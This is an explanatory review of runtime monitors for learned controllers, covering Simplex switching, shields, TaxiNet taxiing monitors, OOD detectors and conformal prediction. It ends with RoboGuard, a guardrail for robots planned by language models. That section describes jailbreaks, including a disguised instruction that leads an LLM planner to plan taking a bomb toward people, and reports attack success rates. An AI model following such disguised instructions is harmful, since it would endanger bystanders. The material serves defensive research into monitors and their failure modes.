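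These tables become enormous as the number of states grows. Könighofer and colleagues describe analysing only the next few steps while the agent is running, but the method they cite has no upper limit on its computing time. Another remedy is to limit how far ahead the shield looks. Researchers did this for 31 Atari games with 43 safety rules and obtained the safest learned players then available, but the shield could not guarantee safety beyond that limit.

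### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex design, once the primary controller was disabled, it stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the network while it is disabled and returns control to it automatically.

The paper uses two conditions for returning control to the network. In the first, the monitor simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control if the network would not trigger the backup again during that time. The second requires the system to be far enough from the boundary. The paper tests the second condition on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that slow it at 1.6 m/s². At full speed the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop, and it must keep another 0.2 metres from obstacles, plus one centimetre for gaps between its sensors. The backup therefore takes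 over if the next step would bring a fast-moving rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing actions, but the rover does not carry them out. A program simulates each action for a single step and assigns it a reward, or a large penalty if it would have triggered the backup. The network can thus learn from its dangerous proposals.

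The rover started from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles, and the backup had to intervene in 456 of these runs. This produced about 71,000 updates to the network. The team then tested the network by itself on 1,000 new runs, ending a run when the network proposed an action that would have triggered the backup:

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
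|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |
| Would have triggered the backup | 100 | 79 | 8 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations the rover met. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the results provide little evidence of how the rover would perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

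The second experiment concerned an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose to dangerous levels, and the device cannot take back a dose. The backup can only switch off the pump, so the monitor has to act before glucose is low, while switching off can still prevent a dangerous drop. The monitor enforces only the lower limit because the backup cannot protect against high glucose, which tends to rise further without insulin.

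The team deliberately undertrained the first network. It triggered the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs, while the retrained network never triggered it in the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the monitor, the original network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. Zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the monitor is still necessary after retraining.

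### Policies that depend on the monitor

A monitor can also run from the start of training, which prevents accidents while the policy experiments, but the policy may never learn what happens when it makes a mistake. Phan and colleagues showed this with a simulated pendulum that a network had to keep upright. In one version, the monitor replaced every dangerous action and the network learned only from the replacements. Tested without the monitor, this network made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. When the network was instead penalized during training for the dangerous actions it proposed, it made no such move in 1,000 runs.

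Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined the problem on a larger scale in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They had found that many earlier comparisons favoured "safe" training methods, for example by giving them easier starting positions, and that almost all the claimed improvement disappeared under equal conditions. They trained 880 policies in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds each, and tested every policy 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

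The tasks included a pendulum and docking with another spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres away and must arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches. The table gives averages for one group of two-dimensional docking policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The monitor for this group was a Simplex switch that simulated its backup controller.

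| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Interventions per run, on | Violations per run, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 | 144 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Monitor, learning from its replacements | 2% | 0% | 456 | 90 |

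The policies in the third row clearly depended on the monitor. They docked in 92% of runs with it. Without it, they docked in only 34% and broke the speed limit for most of each run. They had apparently learned to fly too fast and rely on the monitor to slow them down.

A penalty for each intervention helped only a little here. It worked much better in three dimensions, where 89% of runs succeeded with the monitor on and 92% with it off. Results also varied between random seeds, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always risks making the agent dependent on it. Training without a monitor and penalising violations was the most reliable method overall, but it is possible only where violations during training do no harm.

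The choice of learning algorithm also matters. When trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), policies that learned from the monitor's replacement actions kept the pendulum upright without the monitor, unlike the policies of Phan and colleagues.

### Safety, success and interventions

The docking table can be used to test the claim that safety is independent of the policy. The study counts violations only with the monitor off, but its scores allow an indirect check because each step above the speed limit loses at least 0.1 points. With this monitor on, the five groups averaged between −1.4 and 2.2 points, which is too high for frequent speeding. The monitor evidently enforced the limit for both good and bad policies.

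Another monitor in the study used a formula for the boundary instead of simulating the backup, and it did worse. Policies trained with this monitor but without a penalty averaged −22.5 points with the monitor on, even though 85% of runs ended in a successful docking. No other deduction in the published scoring is large enough to explain this average, so the spacecraft probably exceeded the limit repeatedly while the monitor was active. The theorem holds for any policy, but only if the monitor blocks every command that leads out of the safe set.

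Under the same working monitor, task success ranged from 2% to 92% depending on the policy. The number of interventions ranged from fewer than one per run to 456, in runs averaging about 700 steps. As with Auto GCAS, frequent intervention gives a rare fault more chances to cause harm.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with simple hand-written controllers. The simulation had two connected water tanks that were not allowed to overflow. Whenever the level in the second tank fell below 12 centimetres, it had to rise to 30 centimetres within 30 time units. When the primary controller never opened the inlet, the backup controller took over periodically, just before the deadline became impossible to meet. When the primary controller always added water, the tanks stayed nearly full and control switched rapidly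 between the primary and the backup.

Monitors sometimes block safe actions because they have proved safety for only part of the true safe set. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these false blocks by attempting new proofs during operation. When the primary controller is about to leave the proven region, the program tries to prove that the backup would also be safe from the states beyond it. If the proof succeeds, the program adds those states to the region. The permitted region therefore adapts to the primary controller, while the safety guarantee stays the same. In a simulated car race, one proof took less than a second. Trying to add larger areas at once required fewer proofs, but more attempts failed. Over 7.5 laps, the backup took control 268 times with the largest areas and 123 times with the smallest.

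### Checking a learned safety certificate

Control barrier functions are hard to derive by hand for complicated machines, so researchers also train neural networks to serve as barrier functions. Such a network is a safety certificate only if it satisfies the barrier condition throughout the region it is supposed to protect, and proving this can take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead check the condition while the system is running, and only in the region the system could soon reach.

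Their monitor requires only the limits on the controller's commands, not the controller itself. It uses these limits to compute every state the system could reach within a chosen time. If none is forbidden, it does nothing more. Otherwise, it searches these states for the edge of the certified set. The type of network they use divides the state space into pieces and reduces to a linear formula in each, which makes each piece quick to check. The monitor checks a piece on the edge, then its neighbours, and triggers a fail-safe response if the barrier condition fails in any of them.

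The monitor must look 2ε + h seconds ahead, where ε is the time between observations and h is how long the fail-safe takes to work. A check may take up to ε, and its result must remain valid for another ε until the next result is ready. The soundness theorem holds if every check finishes within ε.

The experiment simulated one satellite approaching another, with an observation every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier had proved the condition everywhere for two small certificates, in 50 and 253 seconds, and the monitor raised no warnings for them. The verifier found an error in a third certificate and stopped without a result on a fourth after two hours. The monitor found flaws in both, and it gave warnings more often when it looked further ahead. With a four-second lookahead, it gave a warning in five of 323 runs for each certificate. With a 20-second lookahead, it did so in 181 runs for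 the third and 164 for the fourth.

A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, so many of these runs might have ended safely. The timing evidence is also incomplete, because the checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average but the theorem requires every check to meet the deadline. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take much longer near the edge of the certified set. A system close to that edge may also leave the set before the fail-safe takes effect.

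### From simulated spacecraft to orbit

Researchers have since moved towards real spacecraft. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes US Air Force research on learned policies for inspecting or docking with other satellites. The runtime assurance system enforces 14 constraints at once, including keeping a safe distance, maintaining battery charge and pointing sensitive instruments away from the Sun. A safety filter handles most of them, and a switching monitor handles those that do not fit the mathematics of barrier functions, such as a limit on total fuel. In the prototype interface, operators can rank the constraints, change their limits or turn them off.

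The programme also worked with researchers at Stanford to verify a docking network directly. They proved that it would eventually dock and never crash from any starting point within a bounded region. This worked only for a small network and simple two-dimensional motion.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned policy steered a CubeSat, a small satellite, in an orbital test. The policy had to point a sensor within 30° of a chosen direction and keep it at least 45° away from the Sun. Before the orbital test, the team ran thousands of simulations, then ten tests on the flight processor and eight that included attitude-control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the commands were calculated, and showed that the policy was issuing them too often for the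 satellite to settle in between.

In orbit, the policy kept the sensor away from the Sun, which after about 1,250 seconds required turning more than 30° from the target. A separate "watchdog" program uses activity inside the network to estimate how well the policy will perform. When the team applied it to the flight data, it predicted the decline from about 900 seconds. The watchdog only gives warnings, while runtime assurance would override the policy. The team leaves the runtime assurance results to a later paper, so the published flight data do not show whether it ever had to intervene.

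## Distribution shift: the TaxiNet taxiing system

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses camera images to locate an aircraft on a runway, so that a simple controller can steer it along the centreline. It often fails in light and weather that its training images did not cover, which makes it useful for studying distribution shift. Taxiing has become a standard test problem, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses it.

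New conditions can affect a monitored system in three ways. If they cause errors only in the primary controller, the monitor's guarantee still holds. The guarantee fails if they make the monitor's model of the machine wrong or cause errors in the perception the monitor relies on.

### From camera image to steering angle

The camera is mounted on the right wing and faces forward. The network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing system of the same design. Its network takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

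Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested this in a flight simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds and began up to 8 metres from the centreline, with the aircraft pointing up to 30° away from it. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and stay there. Boeing at first did not tell the testers which images it had used for training, so they had to find the gaps in the training data themselves.

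In about 4,000 runs at random daylight hours and in random weather, the aircraft passed 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the team repeated failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always passed, so the estimates had caused all these failures.

TaxiNet worked well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated, even though the runway was bright. The aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. The network also steered the aircraft off the runway at an intersection, where the usual markings were missing.

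Retraining on images from many times of day and types of weather raised the pass rate to 82% and removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. A version trained on more evenly spread samples passed 83% of runs and left the runway in only 0.6%. Adding images of the intersection and the start of the runway raised the pass rate to 86% and lowered the rate of leaving the runway to 0.5%, but made the network worse on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues considered a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system.

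### The monitors from Collins Aerospace

The avionics company Collins Aerospace built monitors for a network of this kind in Assured Autonomy, a DARPA research programme. Its partners were Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and the demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without using the neural network:

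- **GPS** adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. This is the preferred estimate.
- **Computer vision** finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can correct the GPS monitor's position.
- **Inertial sensors** add up measured accelerations. They take over if both other estimates are unavailable, starting from the last good position.

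A selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, uses that estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, then issues a normal, slow or halt command. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs meet those specifications.

The slow command is meant to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. Halving an aircraft's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, so the monitor can wait longer before it has to stop the aircraft. In that time, the network may recover or the position estimate may become more certain.

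A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. The system uses it to decide when the aircraft can return to normal speed after an intervention. If this monitor wrongly approves an image, the aircraft may speed up too early, but the position monitors can slow it down again.

### Morning images and afternoon tests

To provoke bad behaviour, the Collins team trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 16:00. They trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases the monitor slowed or halted the aircraft based on its predicted distance from the centreline.

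Cofer presents these runs as demonstrations and gives no count of unsafe deviations or needless stops. They show that the monitor can catch a badly trained network, but not how often it would miss a deviation or stop an aircraft that was steering correctly.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learned a monitor from 500 simulated TaxiNet runs. Their program built a decision tree that used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position to predict whether the aircraft would soon stray more than 2.5 metres from the centreline. The tree mostly raised alerts on clear afternoons, when the shadow was a problem. But the aircraft still strayed near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where black skid marks covered the centreline.

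The team then also gave the program data on skid marks. The new monitor switched to the safe controller, a stand-in for a human driver, after the aircraft had driven over skid marks for ten time steps, and returned control to TaxiNet once the aircraft had left them. The earlier monitor had lacked this input, which the team discovered only because the aircraft kept leaving the centreline in simulation. They had also weighted the learning so that the monitor would miss fewer dangerous situations but raise more false alarms, though they do not report either rate.

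### A confused network and a working monitor

In the Collins tests, changes in lighting could not affect the GPS or inertial estimates. If those estimates and the braking model were accurate, the monitor's guarantee would hold, and the monitor could keep the aircraft on the runway even if the network were useless.

Under distribution shift, a monitor has to intervene more often. In the original TaxiNet tests, the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs, so a monitor guarding the runway edge would have had to act in at least that many, or about once every five and a half minutes of taxiing. With the best retrained network, it would have had to act about once every 100 minutes. These figures come from deliberately difficult starting positions, but they show how much the monitor's workload depends on the network.

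Frequent stops are also dangerous on a runway where other aircraft are about to land, so retraining the network is useful even if the monitor's guarantee does not require it.

### A wrong model of the brakes

A change in conditions can also affect the machine itself. In the earlier braking example, the monitor assumes the robot can brake at 5 m/s². When the robot is moving at 10 m/s, the monitor acts 11 metres from the wall, which leaves ten metres for braking.

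On a wet floor the brakes may manage only 2.5 m/s². The robot then reaches the wall at

v = √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 10) = √50 ≈ 7.1 m/s

It still has half of its kinetic energy, although the sensors were accurate and the monitor acted exactly when its formula required. The monitor would have had to act at 21 metres for it to stop in time.

The Collins monitors depend on such a model too. Their inputs include braking profiles, which the contingency manager needs to predict where the aircraft will stop. If the runway is more slippery than the braking profile allows for, the prediction will be wrong even when the GPS position is accurate. A better neural network would not fix this, because the error is in the part of the system that engineers trust.

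### One image misleads both controller and monitor

A monitor that relies on learned perception can fail together with the controller. Suppose the runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline and the aircraft is 9 metres to the right of it, but a shadow makes the network report 1 metre. The controller barely corrects its course. A monitor that uses the same estimate calculates that the aircraft is 9 metres from the edge instead of 1, so it doesn't intervene.

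False angle-of-attack data caused the opposite error on Qantas Flight 72, making a protection system act when it should not have. In both cases, the monitor's logic may be correct for the data it receives.

Torfah and colleagues suggest that a TaxiNet monitor should use data such as the weather and the time of day rather than the camera images or the network's output. The Collins design follows this advice only in part. Its vision monitor uses conventional edge detection, which is easier to verify than a neural network, but skid marks over the centreline could mislead it too. The vision monitor can also reset the GPS position and provide the inertial monitor's starting point, so its errors could spread to both.

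### Out-of-distribution detectors

One way to deal with misleading images is to use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which compares each input with the training data and rejects it if the difference is too large. Some detectors measure properties of the image, such as brightness. Others measure activity inside the network or the confidence of its output.

The difficulty is that an unusual input is not necessarily an unsafe one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, an influential early statement of this objection, distinguish between the range of the training data and the "model scope", which is the set of inputs for which the network gives the right answer:

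D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) is the correct output. Whether an image resembles the training images does not determine whether the network's output is correct.

One of their networks sorted small pictures into ten categories with 93.7% accuracy. When the team doubled the pictures' brightness, its accuracy was still 80.4%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 original and 1,000 brightened pictures and assumes a perfect OOD detector, which accepts every original picture and rejects every brightened one.

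| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original pictures, all accepted | 937 | 63 misses |
| 1,000 brightened pictures, all rejected | 804 false blocks | 196 |

The detector has made no mistakes at its own task, but it misses 63 of the network's 259 errors (24%) and blocks 804 correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of this kind for 27 collections of unusual images and two types of network. The detectors did best when the unusual images showed objects from categories the network had not been trained to recognize, because it always misclassified them. Even then, they missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. They missed more when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or otherwise altered.

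The danger of a wrong estimate depends on where the aircraft is. An error of half a metre is harmless in the middle of a runway but may be serious near its edge, and an OOD detector does not measure the distance to the edge.

### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both misses and false blocks for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They tested three monitors:

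- The **position monitor** checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the normal range for an approach.
- The **appearance monitor** rejects images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) or number of edges, compared with the training images.
- The **activity monitor** rejects patterns inside the network that differ from those it produced for correct detections.

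The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images of 79 runways, by a strict standard of accuracy. The team then added noise, fog, blur and brightness changes, each at three levels of severity. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all images in each test.

| Images | Monitor | Network wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
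| Ordinary | All three | 20.2 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |
| Light noise | Appearance | 31.9 | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 |
| Heavy fog | Appearance | 29.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 66.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | Appearance | 38.6 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Heavy noise | Activity | 81.6 | 4.7 | 76.9 | 8.5 |

On ordinary images, the three monitors together missed about half the errors and rejected 39% of the correct results. With light noise, the appearance monitor missed no errors, but only because it rejected nearly every image. It mostly failed to detect medium blur, presumably because the blur changed the four measured properties less than the noise did.

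The last row shows the danger of a monitor that depends on the network it is supposed to check. Heavy noise made the network wrong about most images, and the activity monitor missed 94% of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors are sensitive to the same disturbances as the network. They recommend filtering out unusual images first and using the activity monitor only for the rest. They argue that frequent rejections of foggy or noisy images are acceptable because such images are rare. But they conclude that all the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

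### Conformal prediction

A monitor can allow for the possible error in an estimate instead of accepting or rejecting it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for calculating how large that allowance must be. It needs calibration images that were not used in training and for which the true position is known.

Suppose a network's errors on nine calibration images were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 metres. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the probability that it is at most 1.4 metres is at least 90%.

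In general, with n calibration errors and an accepted risk δ, the bound q is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The true value y then satisfies

P(|y − f(x)| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ

If the network estimates that the aircraft is 2 metres to the right of the centreline, the 90% range is from 0.6 to 3.4 metres. A monitor with a limit of 3 metres intervenes, because part of the range lies beyond the limit. If the designers accept a risk of 20%, the bound is the eighth error, 0.9 metres. The range then ends at 2.9 metres, and the monitor allows the aircraft to continue. Safety and availability therefore depend on the risk level the designers choose.

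The method works for any network and any distribution of errors, but the probability applies to a single image. At the 90% level, about ten true positions in every 100 images will fall outside their ranges on average. Taxiing involves many images, so this per-image probability is much weaker than a guarantee that the aircraft never leaves the runway.

### Why the calibration data must match

The argument about the ten places holds only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration errors and the new error is equally probable. Random samples from unchanging conditions are exchangeable. If nine images come from the morning and the tenth from a shadowy afternoon, the errors are not exchangeable, because the afternoon error may nearly always be the largest. The formula still returns 1.4 metres and 90%, and nothing in the result shows that the 90% is no longer guaranteed.

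Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all conditions. If 90% of images come from around noon and their ranges are right 95% of the time, the guarantee still holds when the ranges for the other 10%, taken at dusk, are right only 45% of the time. An aircraft that taxis at dusk would then get far less protection than the stated 90%.

A monitor can also cause a distribution shift. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combined conformal prediction with a shield in a simulated taxiing task that replaced the aircraft with a small wheeled robot. The robot's position was divided into five ranges and its heading into three, giving 15 states. For each image, conformal prediction returned a set of possible states, and the shield permitted only steering commands that were safe enough in all of them.

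The team calculated results for sets with a 95%, 99% and 99.5% probability of containing the true state. Higher probabilities meant fewer failures but required larger sets. If a set contains states on both sides of the taxiway, there may be no command that is safe enough for all of them, and the robot gets stuck. This was fairly rare at 95%, and the robot completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that took the network's estimate as correct. At the higher settings, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

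Scarbro and colleagues did not prove a safety guarantee for the combined system. Their method assumes that the calibration images come from a robot moving without a shield, but the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore which images it takes. They suggest repeatedly collecting new images with the shield running and recalibrating, but leave open whether this would restore the guarantee. Even with perfect perception, the risk permitted for each action accumulates over a run, as it does with other probabilistic shields.

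People can cause a similar shift by reacting to a robot. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) acknowledges that its conformal guarantee may fail when these reactions change the data, and suggests switching to a more conservative safety filter whenever the robot's inferences become unreliable.

### Independent sensors

The most direct protection against misleading images is to measure the same quantity another way, as the GPS and inertial monitors do for TaxiNet. These sensors add cost and weight, and they have their own errors. A GPS monitor that adds up velocities will be 1.5 metres off after 30 seconds if the sideways velocity is wrong by 5 centimetres a second. An inertial monitor with a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² will be 4.5 metres off in the same time. Such monitors need regular corrections from an independent source, which may not always be available.

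For some tasks, no second sensor could do the job. GPS can locate the aircraft on the runway but can't detect a person walking across it. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

In these cases, a monitor can at least check whether the network's outputs are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from GPS receivers, which use more satellites than they need and check for measurements that do not fit the rest. The landing system applies this test to features that a network finds in an image, each with an uncertainty estimate. The test will reveal a single misplaced feature, but it will miss a shift that moves all the features in a consistent way, because they will still be consistent with a wrong position.

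Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components output "unknown" when their assumptions no longer hold, so that the rest of the system does not treat an unreliable estimate as correct. This helps only if the component can detect when this happens and the system has a safe response.

### Margins for the worst case

A monitor can also assume the worst conditions it might meet. For the robot, let d be the measured distance to the wall, e the largest possible measurement error and a_min the weakest possible braking. With speed v and reaction time τ, the condition becomes

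d − e − vτ − v²/(2a_min) ≥ 0

At 10 m/s, with a measurement error of up to 1 metre and braking of at least 2.5 m/s², the monitor must act at 1 + 1 + 20 = 22 metres. This restores the guarantee on the wet floor. On a dry floor with an accurate sensor, the robot stops 11 metres earlier than necessary. Allowing for ice, where braking might fall to 1 m/s², increases the distance to 52 metres, and the robot may then be of little use in a normal building.

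Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, propose a drone monitor that looks up the set of all positions the drone could reach, given limits on the wind and on errors in its measured state. Computing these sets in flight would take too long, so they are computed beforehand and stored in tables, typically for the next 5 to 20 seconds. The sets are deliberately too large, and they grow with the length of the forecast at a rate that depends on the drone's dynamics, so with a long forecast the monitor may forbid safe manoeuvres.

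Choosing a worst case is harder for a neural network than for brakes, because no physical law limits the network's error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) sets limits based on observed errors. It analyses a taxiing controller that must keep an aircraft within 10 metres of the centreline, and assumes that the perception error always takes the most harmful value within the limits. It proves the controller safe from its starting state with limits wide enough to cover 99.68% of the observed errors. The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32%, and new lighting could produce larger errors.

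Designers can also widen conformal ranges to allow for changed conditions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes ranges that stay valid as long as the new conditions are within a fixed statistical distance of the calibration data. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If it is at most 5%, a range calibrated to hold with 95% probability still holds with at least 90% probability.

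This requires more data and wider ranges. With nine calibration errors at the 95% level, the formula gives k = 10, but there is no tenth error, so the method returns no finite bound. It needs at least 19 calibration images. The designers must also choose the distance before seeing the new conditions, and calibration data from the morning can't show whether 5% is enough for the afternoon.

### Updating the monitor during operation

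Online methods adjust the monitor as new data arrive, which avoids permanently wide margins. A robot could measure how quickly it slows down each time it brakes. If it finds that the floor allows only 2.5 m/s², it can start braking at 21 metres next time. But it learns this during its first stop on the slippery floor, when it may hit the wall. Testing the brakes briefly beforehand would reveal the problem earlier, but only for the stretch of floor where the robot tests them.

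Adaptive conformal inference applies the same idea to perception errors. In a simple version with a 90% target, the monitor widens its range by 0.45 metres whenever the true value falls outside it and narrows it by 0.05 metres whenever the value falls inside. Each widening offsets nine narrowings, so in the long run about one value in ten falls outside the range.

If the range starts at 1.4 metres and a change in the light raises the errors to 3 metres, the monitor misses four times before the range reaches 3.2 metres. Any of these misses could put the aircraft off the runway. Afterwards, the range slowly narrows until the next miss, because the rule is designed for 90%, not 100%. The monitor also needs the true position after each estimate, which again requires another sensor.

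*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) makes the related point that safety guarantees from online conformal methods hold only on average over time. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tries to reduce the harm by widening the range more after a serious miss than after a minor one. In its experiments, violations were substantially less frequent and less severe over the long run than with the standard method. The improvement is still an average, and the method adjusts the range only after a miss has occurred.

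Wide ranges can also leave a robot with no acceptable plan. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots moving through crowds, checks a normal plan and a contingency plan against error bounds that it updates during operation. If neither passes, the robot brakes. Braking is a reasonable fallback for a slow robot, but the floor still affects whether it stops in time.

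## RoboGuard: safety rules for robots planned by language models

Engineers can fix in advance how far an aircraft may stray from a centreline, but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language needs rules that depend on its surroundings. Driving down an empty corridor is harmless, but it is dangerous if someone is lying on the floor. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a monitor for robots whose plans come from a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots.

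The LLM planner is the primary controller. It takes a user's instruction and a map, and writes a plan as a list of commands. For example, `goto` drives the robot to a region, and `inspect` makes it examine an object. RoboGuard checks the plan before the robot acts on it, much as other monitors check a software agent's tool calls.

The team worried mainly about jailbreaks, instructions worded to get around an LLM's safety training. Their planner refused nearly all openly harmful requests but accepted most once an attacker disguised them.

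### From general rules to rules for one scene

The robot's designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules in English. The main experiments used three: do not physically harm anyone, respect privacy, and avoid hazardous areas. A second LLM turns these into specific rules for the current scene. The team calls this LLM the "root of trust" because it never receives the user's instruction, so a jailbreak cannot reach it that way. Its only inputs are the general rules, a description of the robot's commands, and a map of regions, objects, people and the connections between them.

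In one simulated test, an attacker tried to make the robot take a bomb to a place where it would hurt people. The planner accepted the disguised instruction, found two people in a region called `ground_21`, and planned to go there and explore. From the same map, the trusted model produced a set of rules in temporal logic, the notation also used for shields. Three of them were:

- **G ¬goto(ground_21)**: never go to this region, because a person is there.
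- **G ¬inspect(person_1)**: never inspect this person, because that would violate their privacy.
- **G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1))**: after going to the doorway, eventually do something else, so as not to block it.

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The trusted model also writes out its reasoning for each rule. In a separate test without this reasoning, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, because the model overlooked some hazards and wrote some incorrect rules.

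### Checking the plan

RoboGuard combines the rules into one formula and converts it into an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads commands. For the first rule, the automaton starts in the state "kept" and moves permanently to "broken" if it reads `goto(ground_21)`. For the doorway rule, `goto(doorway_1)` moves it to "pending", and any other command moves it back to "clear". RoboGuard accepts a plan only if the automaton ends in a permitted state. The bomb plan breaks the first rule with its first command, so RoboGuard rejects it.

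The paper describes this stage as finding the plan that follows the original as closely as the rules allow. If the original plan was to inspect a desk, drive to `ground_21` and return, this could mean keeping the first and last steps. But the published algorithm simply returns the original plan if it passes and the safety formula if it doesn't. The formula limits what the robot may do but does not specify its next step, so the planner or another program must still produce a new plan.

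### A guarantee about the formula

Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the output of the second stage always satisfies the safety formula, whatever plan the LLM proposes. But a separate, trusted LLM wrote the formula, and the proof doesn't establish that the formula captures the real hazard. The team acknowledges this and attributes the failures in its experiments to missing or unsuitable rules. In some tests, for example, the trusted LLM had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

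Taken literally, the formula for the doorway rule still lets the robot block the doorway, which the rule is meant to prevent. A plan can send the robot to the doorway and then have it answer the user from there, which satisfies the formula because answering is a different command from `goto(doorway_1)`.

A formula can also forbid too much. The rule against entering `ground_21` does not mention a bomb, so it would stop the robot from taking a first-aid kit to someone there. For a disaster-response test, the team dropped the general rules about harm and privacy and told RoboGuard not to obstruct first responders. The robot could then do tasks such as triaging injured people.

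The map must be accurate too. If the robot's object detector misses the people in `ground_21`, the trusted model lacks the information it needs to forbid the region. The plan would then satisfy the formula and still send the robot towards them.

### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

The team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit, entering a dangerous area and secretly watching someone. They wrote ten versions of each request and tried each one on three types of simulated map, for 210 trials per attack. The table shows how often an unsafe plan from the robot's planner got through.

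| Type of instruction | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request disguised with a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
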